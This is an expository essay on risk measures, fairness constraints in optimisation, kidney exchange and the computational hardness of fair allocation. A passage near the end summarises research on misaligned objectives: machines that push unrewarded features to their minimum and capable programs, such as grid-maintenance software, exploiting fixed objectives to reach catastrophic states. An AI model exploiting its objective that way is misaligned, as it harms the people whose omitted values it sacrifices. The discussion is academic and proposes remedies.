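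Expected shortfall is also harder than value at risk to back-test, or check against actual results. A supervisor can count breaches, the days when the loss exceeds value at risk, but no single day can confirm or refute a forecast of the average of rare losses. The back-testing chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* therefore still uses 99% value at risk. An accurate model should have two or three breaches in 250 days. With up to four, the bank's capital multiplier stays at 1.5. With five to nine, it rises to between 1.70 and 1.92. With ten or more, it becomes 2, or the bank may lose permission to use the model.

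Even counting breaches is a weak test. If days are independent, an accurate model has five or more breaches about 11% of the time, while a model that breaches twice as often as it should still has four or fewer about 44% of the time. The test also ignores the size of each breach, so a model could pass it while badly underestimating the losses that expected shortfall is supposed to capture.

The capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* addresses thin data by requiring banks to look further back. A bank has to find the 12 months in which its present holdings would have lost the most, in a period reaching back to 2007 or earlier. Many of today's prices have no record that long, so the bank calculates expected shortfall for those 12 months from a smaller set of prices and scales it up. If that figure is 80, and today's expected shortfall is 50 with all prices but 40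 with the smaller set, the result is 80 × 50/40 = 100. The rules also count only half the benefit of spreading risk across types of market, such as shares and currencies, by averaging the figure for all holdings combined and the sum of the figures for each type. If the two loans were two such types, the result would be halfway between 103.2 and 160, or 131.6.

The agreed formula is not yet widely used. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) reports that Canada and Japan have applied the new standards, while the EU has twice postponed them, to January 2027. Britain expects to apply the part on banks' own models in 2028. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026 without a starting date. The Commission says it worries that European banks would be at a disadvantage if they had to comply first, though it also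 mentions technical problems with the tests that models must pass. According to Rau-Bredow, the international association of insurance supervisors accepted in 2017 that expected shortfall was better in theory but supported value at risk on practical grounds.

### Penalties and limits

A programmer can use a measure of risk as a penalty or as a limit. With a penalty, the program maximises

expected profit − w × expected shortfall,

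where the weight w says how much profit a unit of risk is worth. Suppose the lender would earn 20 in interest either from one large loan or from two small ones. Both options have an expected loss of 8, which leaves 12. With w = 0.1, the large loan scores 12 − 16 = −4 and the two small ones 12 − 10.3 = 1.7, so the program spreads the money.

With a limit, the program maximises expected profit subject to a condition such as

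P(L > ℓ) ≤ 5%.

This is a chance constraint, a limit that a solution may break in at most a set share of cases. It is the same as requiring that value at risk be at most ℓ, so it can also penalize spreading risk across loans. If the lender allows at most a 5% chance of losing anything, the single large loan is acceptable because its chance of loss is 4%, but the two small loans together are not, because their chance of loss is 7.84%.

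Chance constraints are popular because people find them easy to state. Suppose a city is deciding where to station its ambulances and has 1,000 simulated days to plan with. It wants every emergency call answered within ten minutes on at least 950 of them, so the program may fail on 50. In symbols, each day s gets a variable zₛ, which is 1 if the program gives up on that day and 0 if it does not:

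longest waitₛ ≤ 10 + M × zₛ, with z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₀₀₀ ≤ 50,

where M is a number so large that the first condition has no effect when zₛ is 1. The program has to choose which 50 days to ignore, and there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to do so.

A plan that has to meet the limit on only a set share of days will leave out the days that are most expensive to cover. If those are the snowy days when ambulances struggle to reach one hilly district, the plan can leave that district without cover whenever it snows and still meet the limit, with no penalty in the formula. To prevent this, the city would need a separate limit for each district, or a limit on how long anyone waits on the days left out.

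A limit on expected shortfall avoids the choice of days. With 1,000 equally likely scenarios and a level of 95%, expected shortfall is the smallest value of

t + (1/50) × the sum of max(Lₛ − t, 0) over all scenarios,

where the program may choose any number t. This contains no yes-or-no variables, so it usually gives a much easier problem. It is also stricter. Expected shortfall is never less than value at risk at the same level, so a plan that keeps expected shortfall below ℓ also satisfies the chance constraint.

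Constrained reinforcement learning also uses limits. It trains a program to maximise its reward over many steps while keeping a second quantity, such as harm, below a limit. Researchers have trained language models this way, rewarding helpful answers and limiting the average harm score. A limit on the average controls only expected loss. A program that causes 1 unit of harm in every run has the same average as one that causes 1,000 units in one run out of 1,000 and none in the rest. Their expected shortfalls at the 95% level, meaning the average harm in the worst 5% of runs, are 1 and 20, so a developer worried about rare disasters should limit expected shortfall instead.

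### Questions the axioms leave open

Rau-Bredow rejects subadditivity as a general principle because it overlooks who bears a loss. Suppose that after a bad year bank A has assets of 50 and bank B has 100, and each owes 90. The table shows what everyone receives if the banks stayed separate and if they merged before that year, assuming all creditors rank equally.

| | Separate banks | Merged bank |
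|---|---|---|
| A's creditors | 50 | 75 |
| B's creditors | 90 | 75 |
| Owners | 10 | 0 |

The total is 150 both times. Creditors as a group do better after the merger, which supports the axiom. But B's creditors lose 15 that they would otherwise have kept, and if those creditors are banks themselves, they may now fail too. Keeping the banks separate prevents one bank's losses from spreading to the other's creditors.

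This is a good objection to using the axioms to measure the harm that a bank's failure does to others. It is weaker within a single bank, where one owner bears the gains and losses of every desk, and Rau-Bredow accepts subadditivity for the clearing house. Positive homogeneity has a similar limitation. Doubling a very large holding may more than double the risk, because selling it can push its price down.

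Like the players' total in the prisoner's dilemma, a single figure for losses does not show how they are spread. A loss of 100 for one family counts the same as a loss of 1 for each of 100 families.

Cash invariance assumes that money can offset any loss. That is reasonable for a bank, whose losses are money, but it makes little sense for a wrongful arrest or a death, which have no agreed price. A programmer can assign them a price anyway, and the axioms will hold whatever price the programmer chooses.

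Finally, someone has to supply the probabilities, such as the 4% that the loan example took as given. When a bank has too few observed prices to model a risk, the Basel Committee requires it to use a stress scenario. If the bank cannot produce one that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the largest possible loss. Politics can also determine a probability. Under the Commission's June 2026 act, banks that use their own models of default risk multiply a government's probability of default by zero. Expected shortfall calculated from that figure is still coherent, but it leaves out the risk of a government default.

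### Whether a person has a measurable risk

Governments also score people for risks, such as the risk that a benefits claimant is committing fraud. Amnesty International's report *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) calls for a ban on such profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. It draws on 133 academic publications, and one of its headings is "Risk is neither observable nor measurable".

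A propensity to commit crime is arguably a construct, because nobody can detect it without relying on human judgements about what is criminal. Governments therefore use proxies, such as arrests. From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities scored applications for benefits by their resemblance to earlier applications that had contained inaccuracies. This meant that an honest mistake counted towards a person's supposed risk of fraud. "Non-Dutch nationality" was one of the criteria, so foreign residents were more likely to face investigation.

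Amnesty International accepts that detecting credit card fraud is different from detecting benefits fraud. A bank can phone the customer and ask whether a payment was genuine, so it soon learns whether its suspicion was right. Establishing benefits fraud means proving that the person intended to cheat, which can take years and a court case.

A defender of risk scores could reply that nobody can observe the risk of a single loan either. The lender's 4% means that about four in every 100 similar loans fail, and anyone can check that by counting. A score for people can pass the same test, called calibration. Rejecting a number because it can't be observed in a single case would also mean rejecting insurance premiums and weather forecasts.

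This reply answers the heading, but it doesn't justify most of the systems the report describes. Counting works only if the records show what really happened, and for benefit fraud they often don't. Even with perfect records, two calibrated scores that use different information could put the same person's risk at 2% and 6%. Both would be correct, because each describes a group of similar people rather than that person alone.

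Advocates of profiling also say that it makes decisions more consistent and directs scarce investigators to where they are most useful. An office that cannot check everyone has to choose whom to check, and choosing at random may mean investigating more innocent people for each fraud it finds. Amnesty International answers that detecting more violations than random checks is not the same as reducing fraud, and cannot justify treating marginalised groups differently. Sweden suspended one system in November 2025, but according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026), governments are still expanding their use of such tools.

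The comparison with loans also leaves out who is harmed by the errors. A lender chooses to take a 4% risk and bears any loss. If a benefits office investigates 100 people with an accurate 4% risk of fraud, about 96 of them have done nothing wrong but still bear the burden of being investigated. An objective that counts only the money recovered ignores that burden.

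## Writing the goal into the optimisation, and what it costs

A lender can write risk into an optimisation program as a penalty or as a limit. A programmer can write in fairness in either of those ways, make it the whole objective, or put the goals in strict order, so that the second matters only when options tie on the first. All four methods require someone to decide how much of one good thing to give up for another, although in some of them that decision is hard to see.

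### Three timetables

Suppose a city has to choose one of three bus timetables, and only two residents, Hana and Ivan, use the buses. The table shows how many hours a month each timetable would save them.

| Timetable | Hana | Ivan | Total | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 20.25 |

A program that maximises the total of the shares picks A. One that maximises their product, known as Nash welfare, picks B. A max-min (or maximin) program, which maximises the smallest share, picks C.

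Max-min compares timetables only by their smallest share. If a fourth timetable saved Hana 5 hours and Ivan 4.5, max-min would rate it no better than C, although Hana would gain and nobody would lose. Leximin would prefer the fourth timetable because it compares the smallest shares first, then the second smallest if those are tied, and so on. It still gives the worst off absolute priority, which was Harsanyi's complaint about maximin. For example, it would choose C over a timetable that saved Hana 100 hours and Ivan 4.4.

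### A weight is an exchange rate

A city that cares about both the total and the worst-off resident could maximise

total + w × smallest share.

Timetables A, B and C then score 11 + w, 10 + 4w and 9 + 4.5w. A scores highest if w is below 1/3, B if w is between 1/3 and 2, and C if w is above 2.

These thresholds are exchange rates between the total and the smallest share. Moving from A to B lowers the total by one hour and raises the smallest share by three, so it is worthwhile if an extra hour in the smallest share is worth at least a third of an hour of the total. Moving from B to C lowers the total by another hour and raises the smallest share by only half an hour, so the rate has to be at least 2. Ivan's hours already count once in the total, so at w = 2 each of them counts as much as three of Hana's for as long as he has fewer, and a council can debate whether that is too much.

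Other formulas make the rate harder to see. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, describe a family called α-fairness, which engineers first used to share out capacity in communication networks. With uᵢ for person i's share, the program maximises

(1/(1 − α)) × the sum of uᵢ^(1 − α),

or the sum of the logarithms when α is 1. Setting α to 0 gives the total, 1 gives the product, and as α grows without limit the rule becomes max-min. For the timetables, the choice moves from A to B at an α of about 0.23 and from B to C at about 5.7. Hardly anyone on a council could say whether they believe in an α of 5 or of 6. Sundar and colleagues report that users typically solve the problem for several values and then look at the results. That seems the right way round to me­thodically minded officials and sceptical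 councillors alike: people who can't choose an α can usually choose a timetable, and their choice reveals the range of α they accept.

### Constraints and strict orders

The city could instead require that everyone save at least four hours. This rules out A, and the program picks B because it has the higher total of the remaining two. The choice implies an exchange rate between the total and the smallest share, even though nobody stated one. The city gave up one hour of the total to raise the smallest share by three hours, but declined to give up another hour to raise it by a further half hour. Any w between 1/3 and 2 would have led to the same choice. When there are many finely graded options, a programmer can calculate the implied rate directly as the amount the total would rise if the city relaxed its requirement by one unit. Economists call this a shadow price.

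A weight and a constraint that lead to the same choice now may lead to different ones if the savings change. Suppose a new express route means that A would save Hana 30 hours instead of 10. Under the constraint, the program would still pick B, giving up 21 hours of the total to save Ivan three more. With a weight of 1, it would switch to A and leave Ivan with one hour. A constraint therefore suits a minimum that the city thinks it owes to everyone, while a weight suits a goal that it is willing to trade off against others. However, if the city required five hours for everyone, no timetable would qualify and the program would return nothing.

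Constraints can also select solutions that no weight would. If we add a timetable D that saves Hana 8.5 hours and Ivan 2, for a total of 10.5, a requirement that each person save at least two hours selects D. But D beats A only if w is above 1/2 and beats B only if w is below 1/4, so no weight selects it. A team that showed the council only the winner for each possible weight would therefore leave D out.

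Some constraints limit inequality instead of setting a minimum. Sundar and colleagues propose one that is equivalent to a floor on Jain's index,

(sum of the shares)² / (n × the sum of the squared shares),

which is 1 when all n shares are equal and 1/n when one person has everything. A scores 0.60, B 0.96 and C 1, so a floor of 0.9 picks B. They prove that raising the floor can never increase the best achievable efficiency, because a stricter limit only removes options. However, an index of equality can favour a worse result for somebody and a better one for nobody. A timetable that saved both residents four hours would score 1, ahead of B, although Hana would lose two hours and Ivan would gain none. A minimum share doesn't have this fault.

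The city might rank its goals in a strict order, maximising the smallest share first and using the total only to break ties, which picks C. People then don't have to name an exchange rate, but the order implies an infinite one, since any gain in the smallest share outweighs any loss in the total.

All of these constraints leave the objective unchanged. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that matches drivers with riders to maximise profit and keep wages low. A constraint could ensure that drivers from every demographic group earn similar amounts, but they would all still be underpaid.

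### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the largest ratio, over all possible cases, of the unconstrained optimum to the best result that meets the requirement. The same ratio can be calculated for a single case. If the city wants the largest total, the ratio is 11/10 = 1.10 when B is required and 11/9 = 1.22 when C is required. For the council that wanted at least two restaurant inspections on each side of the river, it was 1.52/1.42, or 1.07.

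Requiring EF1 can greatly reduce the total value. Suppose 100 people share 100 items. Ten of them are collectors, who each value a separate set of ten items at 0.1 apiece and the rest at zero. The other 90 people value every item at 0.01, so each person's values add up to 1. Giving each collector their set produces a total of 10. Under EF1, each of the 90 must get at least one item, because if one of them had none, nobody could hold more than one and an item would be left over. That leaves at most ten items for the collectors, so the total is at most 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, which is smaller by a factor of about 5.3. With 10,000 people, 10,000 items and 100 collectors, the factor is about 50.

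A hundred times as many people makes the ratio roughly ten times as large, and this pattern is general. Lam, Li and Sun (2025), in *The (Exact) Price of Cardinality for Indivisible Goods*, report that the price of EF1 grows with the square root of the number of people. Their own results concern a simpler rule, a cap of k items per person. With m items, the total can fall by a factor of at most

½ × (1 + √(1 + (m − 1)/k)).

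For 17 items and nine people, a cap of two can halve the total, while a cap of four can reduce it by a factor of at most 1.62. A planner can work out the worst loss before choosing the cap. A cap can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. Suppose eight of the nine people each want a different item, and the ninth values the other nine items equally. Everyone can get all they want without a cap, but a cap of two leaves the ninth person with only two of those nine items.

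The price of fairness depends heavily on the setting. *Settling PROPm and PROPavg in Graphical Resource Allocation* (Li, Sun and Wang, 2026) studies cases where each item can go to only two people, as when two teachers are qualified for each course. For one weakened form of proportionality, the price is exactly 2, however many people take part. The loss can be much larger when a division also affects people who get nothing from it. *Fair Division with Social Impact* (Flammini, Greco and Varricchio, 2024) includes the case of a government assigning environmental projects to companies. Suppose ten companies want 90 projects equally, but only one company would cut emissions. EF1 gives each company nine projects, so society gets a tenth of the possible reduction.

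The effect of requiring fairness also depends on how it is measured. For chores, the best unconstrained division may have almost no cost, so the ratio of the fair total to the best total has no upper limit. *A Fair Allocation is Approximately Optimal for Indivisible Chores, or Is It?* (Li, Sun and Xing, 2024) uses the difference instead, and proves that EF1 never has to raise the total by more than one person's cost of doing all the chores. If that cost is 1 and fairness raises the total from 0.001 to 0.5, the ratio is 500 and the difference is 0.499. I would hesitate to call either figure wrong, but a household would probably care about the difference.

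### Kidney exchange

Worst cases are poor forecasts, so it helps to look at a real allocation problem, kidney exchange. Many people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but is not a medical match. A kidney exchange lets these pairs swap donors. In a cycle, each patient receives a kidney from the previous patient's donor. A chain starts with a donor who is not paired with a patient. That donor gives to a patient in the exchange, whose own donor gives to the next patient, and so on.

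Kidney exchanges usually look for the plan with the most transplants or the highest total value. This works against highly sensitised patients, who are hard to match because their blood reacts badly to most donors' organs. Their median wait is about three times as long. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2017) examines two earlier ways of helping them. A strict order considers only plans that give these patients as many transplants as possible, or at least a set share of that number. A weight counts each of their transplants as 1 + γ instead of 1.

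In a standard random model of a large exchange, fairness to these patients reduces the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6%. Donors without a patient never increase this bound, and the loss disappears once there is more than one of them for every eight patient-donor pairs. But real exchanges are sparser than the model, and McElfresh and Dickerson prove that both rules can lose nearly all the transplants in the worst case. For example, a donor might be able either to start a chain of ten transplants among easily matched patients or to give to one highly sensitised patient whose own donor matches nobody. The exchange would choose the one transplant over the ten under the strict order or with any γ above 9, which a committee may not realise when it awards generous priority points.

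Their remedy gives priority to the disadvantaged group until the loss becomes too large, then switches to the total. Policymakers set the limit. On data from a large exchange, it kept the loss within bounds while still favouring highly sensitised patients where possible. The remedy extends a rule by Hooker and Williams, which scores a plan as twice the smaller share plus Δ if the gap between two shares is at most Δ, and as the total otherwise. The older rule picks timetable A when Δ is below 2 and C when it is above, and never the compromise B, so anyone adopting a rule that switches between objectives should check where its choice jumps.

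Other studies estimate that few transplants are lost. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) calculates from a model that large exchanges with realistic mixes of blood types lose less than 1% of transplants, as long as fewer than 40% of patients are highly sensitised. In an exchange that arranges 1,000 transplants a year, a 1% loss would mean ten fewer patients receive one. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025), a survey, describes a test on data from the Dutch national programme in which changing the selection rule reduced the number of transplants by at most one a year and significantly increased the recipients' expected years of healthy life.

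Even a small loss of efficiency doesn't settle which patients to favour. *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019) compares giving priority to highly sensitised patients with giving it to those who can't wait long, and finds an advantage in the second policy under the standard model. A program can calculate the efficiency lost under either policy, but people have to decide which patients have the stronger claim.

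### Paying in accuracy

When a program makes predictions, fairness usually costs accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues define a person's loss as their score if they lack the property and one minus their score if they have it. Among calibrated scorings, the one with the smallest total loss gives everyone the best available estimate of their own chance, and every other scoring has a strictly larger loss. So unless this most accurate scoring already meets the three fairness conditions in their theorem, any scoring that does meet them is less accurate. (When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no scoring meets them at all.)

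The loss can benefit no one. Suppose two groups of equal size both have a base rate of 50%. Tests work well for the first group, where half the people have a 90% chance of a disease and half have a 10% chance. They work badly for the second, where the chances are 60% and 40%. Under the most accurate scoring, people with the disease average 0.82 in the first group and 0.52 in the second, which violates one of the conditions. Raising the 0.52 requires better information. Without it, the only option is to make the first group's scores less informative, for example by giving 15 of every 16 members a score of 0.5. This raises the first group's average loss from 0.18 to 0.48 without helping the second group.

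### Whether the trade-off is real

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to the assumption that fairness and accuracy inherently conflict. In most such research, accuracy means agreement with recorded labels, which may reflect past discrimination. They give the example of American lending, where redlining caused banks to label qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters.

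In a hypothetical example of the objection, two groups each have 100 loan applicants, 80 of whom would repay. The records correctly list 80 good risks in the first group but only 60 in the second, because past lenders wrongly marked 20 people as bad risks.

| Program | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | Agreement with records | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the records | 80 | 60 | 100% | 90% |
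| Approves everyone who would repay | 80 | 80 | 90% | 100% |

A researcher who trusted the records would report that equal approval rates lowered accuracy by ten points, when accuracy had in fact risen by ten points. Cooper and Abrams conclude that the "accuracy" such studies weigh against fairness is past unfairness. They cite Wick and colleagues, who noticed that researchers acknowledge biased labels when designing a fair program but forget about them when evaluating it.

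The cost algorithm from American hospitals is a real example of the same kind. Changing its label from spending to chronic conditions looks like a loss when the results are judged by spending, but a gain when they are judged by illness.

But correct labels would not remove every trade-off. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the labels are right and that the program knows everyone's true chance, yet fairness still reduces accuracy in their result. The chain of ten transplants doesn't depend on labels. The criticism therefore applies to many measured trade-offs but doesn't refute the general idea of a trade-off. Cooper and Abrams mostly object to the word "inherent", and they accept that researchers have identified conditions under which the conflict vanishes.

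They also observe that "the cost of fairness" could just as well be called "the cost of accuracy", and that the usual phrase implies only fairness needs justifying. This point about wording is reasonable, and it applies to the buses. Choosing B leaves the city an hour worse off in total, while choosing A leaves Ivan three hours worse off.

Their last objection is to a popular remedy, collecting more data about the disadvantaged group. Better tests for the second group of patients would make its scores more accurate without making anyone else's less accurate. But marginalised groups often face more surveillance already, so Cooper and Abrams suggest adding a limit on surveillance as a constraint. How strict that limit should be surely depends on what the data is for, since patients may welcome a better diagnostic test but few people would welcome more police records about their neighbourhood.

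### What it costs to leave a goal out

Calculating a price of fairness means taking the main objective as given. Leaving something people value out of that objective also causes a loss. Suppose an office divides ten hours of staff time between speed (s hours) and courtesy (c hours), and the true value of its service is √s + √c. It currently spends two hours on speed and eight on courtesy. A new manager measures only speed and keeps increasing it.

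| Hours on speed | Hours on courtesy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The service improves at first. A manager who evaluated the policy after moving three hours would call it a success, but would then lose 29% of the best possible value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about incomplete objectives. In their model, limited resources force trade-offs between the features of the world that people care about, and a machine's objective mentions only some of those features. Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower one slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature it is rewarded for, and score higher. Their second theorem is that if an omitted feature can fall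 far enough, the machine eventually pushes the world's true value to people below any given level.

This depends on an assumption about what people want, which is roughly that moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are a typical reason this holds, as with the square roots in the office example. If the true value were simply s + c, an hour of courtesy would always be worth exactly an hour of speed, and ignoring courtesy would lose no value. The size of the loss also depends on how low the minimum is. Courtesy can't fall below zero hours, so the office's loss stops at 3.16.

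Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a simulated platform that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Whichever two of these four go into the objective, total value eventually falls below its starting level. According to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers questioned how far such results apply to current real-world settings. The doubt is reasonable, because real companies rarely optimise one formula for ever.

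The paper proposes two remedies that build on this. The first is to forbid the machine to change anything its objective omits, so that every gain it makes is a true gain, but this requires knowing what was omitted. The second is to revise the objective regularly. When the office spends two hours on speed and eight on courtesy, an extra hour on speed is worth about twice as much as one on courtesy, so the manager is right to reward speed for now. At five hours each, the extra hours are worth the same, and the manager should stop rewarding speed. For regular revision to work, the machine must sacrifice omitted things only when it gains something from it, and must change the world slowly enough for people to react.

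*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that reward outcomes, and gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system produces a catastrophe. Its example is a program that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the program acted at random, it would do little harm, because it would struggle to get a change accepted. A very capable program is dangerous because it can reach extreme states that score well and that nobody thought to rule out. Specifying an objective that ruled them all out would take an impractical amount of information. Limiting the program's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as the office would have done best with a manager able to move only three hours.

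These are theorems about a model, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of programs exploiting their objectives have been harmless and that designers could usually fix them by changing the objective. That record supports revising objectives regularly, at least for systems that people can still correct. But the office's manager would have to notice that courtesy was falling, and so would need to monitor complaints even if the formula never included them.

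## Solving the combinatorial problem that results

Even when a formula defines a social goal exactly, there may be too many possibilities for a computer to check. Suppose four people divide 20 items. Each item can go to any of the four, so there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible allocations.

A program can maximize the total value without searching through all the possible allocations. It gives each item to whoever values it most, because the best place for the clock doesn't depend on who has the piano. When the objective is to make the smallest share as large as possible, the best place for the clock does depend on who gets the other items, since the clock may be all that one person gets. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025) contrast these two objectives in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*. With additive values, the first takes a single pass through the items,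 while the second is NP-hard.

Social requirements often have this effect because they link choices that a program could otherwise make separately. Some of these links leave the problem easy. When the council required two restaurant inspections on each side of the river, the program could still pick the two riskiest restaurants on each side and then the riskiest one left. But *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that choosing a group of people and a prediction rule together can be NP-hard even when a program could choose either one alone very quickly.

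### Two equal shares

Suppose two people agree that five items are worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and they want to split them equally. They can, because 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4 both equal 15. A natural shortcut misses this split. It hands out the items from the most valuable down, always to whoever has less so far. One person gets 8, the other gets 7 and 6, and the first gets 5. Both then have 13, so the 4 goes to either of them, which leaves them with 17 and 13.

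Deciding whether such a split exists is the Partition problem in computer science. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, contrast NP with P, the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Partition is one of the hardest problems in NP, and nobody knows a quick method that works for every case. Maximising the smallest share is at least as hard, because a program that could always find the largest possible smallest share would also let us solve Partition by comparing its answer with half the total.

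"NP-hard" describes the worst cases and how the work grows. A computer that checked a billion allocations a second would get through 1.1 trillion in about 18 minutes, but with 40 items it would need 38 million years. Many cases are much easier. If two heirs value 40 items in whole pounds and the total is £100,000, a program can go through the items one by one, keeping a list of the sums that one share could reach, which never has more than 100,001 entries.

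"NP-hard" also does not mean that the work must grow exponentially. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectured that the work must grow exponentially for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. (Partition is the case where the target is half the total.) The established methods take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers, and a separate result in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lowers this only to 2^(0.49n). The 3-SAT algorithm also has no practical use yet because, according to Szeider in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

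### When people with the same record must share a score

Subset Sum also arises in designing fair risk scores. When two groups have equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' fairness conditions, but a useful score has to separate people at least a little. Kleinberg and colleagues asked how hard it is to determine whether a useful score can also meet the conditions if everyone with the same record must get the same score.

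A program that assigns scores sorts records into bins and gives each bin a score equal to the share of its people who have the property. Suppose two equally common records carry chances of 40% and 60%. In separate bins, people with the property average 0.52, because more of them are in the 60% bin. In one bin, they average 0.50. The drop is proportional to the square of the gap between the two chances, which allows someone to build a Subset Sum question into a scoring problem:

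1. Take any list of numbers and a target.
2. Give group 1 just two records, equally common. If they share a bin, everyone in group 1 gets the base rate, and the fairness conditions then force the same score on group 2. A useful score must therefore keep them apart, which fixes the average score of group 1's people with the property.
3. Give group 2 a pair of records for each number on the list, with a gap proportional to the number's square root. Merging a pair then lowers group 2's average by an amount proportional to the number itself.
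4. Space the pairs so widely that merging records from different pairs would lower the average too far.
5. Choose group 1's chances so that its average lies below group 2's unmerged average by exactly the amount that corresponds to the target.

The two groups' averages now match only if the program merges pairs whose numbers add up to the target. If the target is 12, for example, merging the pairs for 3 and 9 works. A quick method for finding useful fair scores would therefore also solve Subset Sum quickly. Because the groups in this proof are artificial, it shows that some cases are hard, but not that a court's records would be.

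If people with the same record may get different scores, for instance at random, the scoring no longer has to hit a target exactly. Suppose one calibrated way of scoring favours group 1 by 0.03 and another favours group 2 by 0.01. Applying the first to a random quarter of people and the second to the rest brings the difference between the groups to zero. But Kleinberg and colleagues did not know of a quick way to find the most accurate fair score in this version of the problem, or even to tell whether a useful one exists. Many people would also call it unfair in itself for two defendants with identical records to get different scores by chance.

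### Subgroups

A program can treat every listed group alike and still mistreat a combination of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by race and by gender, and a program that accepts only Black men and white women.

| Share accepted | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
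| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compared men with women, and then Black people with white people, would find nothing wrong. The remedy is to check combinations of attributes too, but their number grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full intersections, which specify every attribute. Including broader groups such as "disabled women", where each attribute can be yes, no or ignored, brings the total to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions. A computer can check that many in moments, but 30 attributes give about 206 trillion.

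Kearns and colleagues measure how badly a program treats a subgroup g by

(g's share of the population) × |flagging rate in g − overall flagging rate|,

and require this to be below some limit for every subgroup in a chosen collection. To find the worst subgroup, an auditor looks for a rule about people's protected attributes that predicts the program's decisions. If "disabled and female" predicts rejection well, disabled women are being rejected unusually often. Finding the best such rule when none fits perfectly is a known problem, agnostic learning, and Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to a weak form of it. Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for conjunctions, so auditing is too.

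The equivalence also helps auditors, because ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used fast regression as the auditor in a game. In each round, a learner proposes a prediction rule and the auditor replies with the subgroup the rule treats worst. On a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, this produced reasonably accurate predictions with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large collection of subgroups. A mistreated subgroup may still exist, however, when the regression finds none. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) adds hardness results and notes that much of the progress has been on collections small enough to list.

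Small subgroups raise a statistical problem that more computing cannot solve. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that a subgroup may have too few members to prove bias, however large the disparity. Suppose a program rejects half of all applicants, including all four members of some subgroup. Chance alone would reject all four one time in 16, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An auditor who tested 59,049 groups at that threshold could also expect up to about 2,950 false alarms from a fair program.

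Kearns and colleagues are less worried about data, partly because their measure multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. A gap of 50 percentage points in 1% of the population counts the same as a gap of five points in 10% of it. This weighting makes the measure easier to estimate, but it gives little protection to very small groups.

Someone also has to decide which subgroups a program must treat fairly. It can't be fair to every possible subgroup, because any imperfect program is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) raises the question of where to stop. Its figures of six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations give 2,520 combinations, even without age or education.

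### Coalitions

A similar subgroup problem arises in cooperation. An agreement among several parties may collapse if some of them could do better by leaving together, so a designer may want to ensure that no coalition could gain by leaving. There are 2ⁿ − 1 possible coalitions among n parties, counting single parties and the whole group.

Suppose three delivery firms can save 120 a day by sharing vans. Any two could save 90 without the third, and one alone saves nothing. If the three split the savings equally, each gets 40, so any two get 80 between them and would gain by leaving. No other split prevents this, because each of the three pairs needs at least 90. Those amounts add up to 270 and count each firm twice, so the three would have to save at least 135 together. If they saved 150, equal shares would be stable because each pair would get 100.

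Three firms have only seven coalitions to check, but the number roughly doubles with each new party.

| n | Ways to give n items to four people | Conjunctions of n attributes | Coalitions of n parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 million | 59,049 | 1,023 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | about 3.5 billion | about 1 million |
| 30 | about 1.2 quintillion | about 206 trillion | about 1.1 billion |

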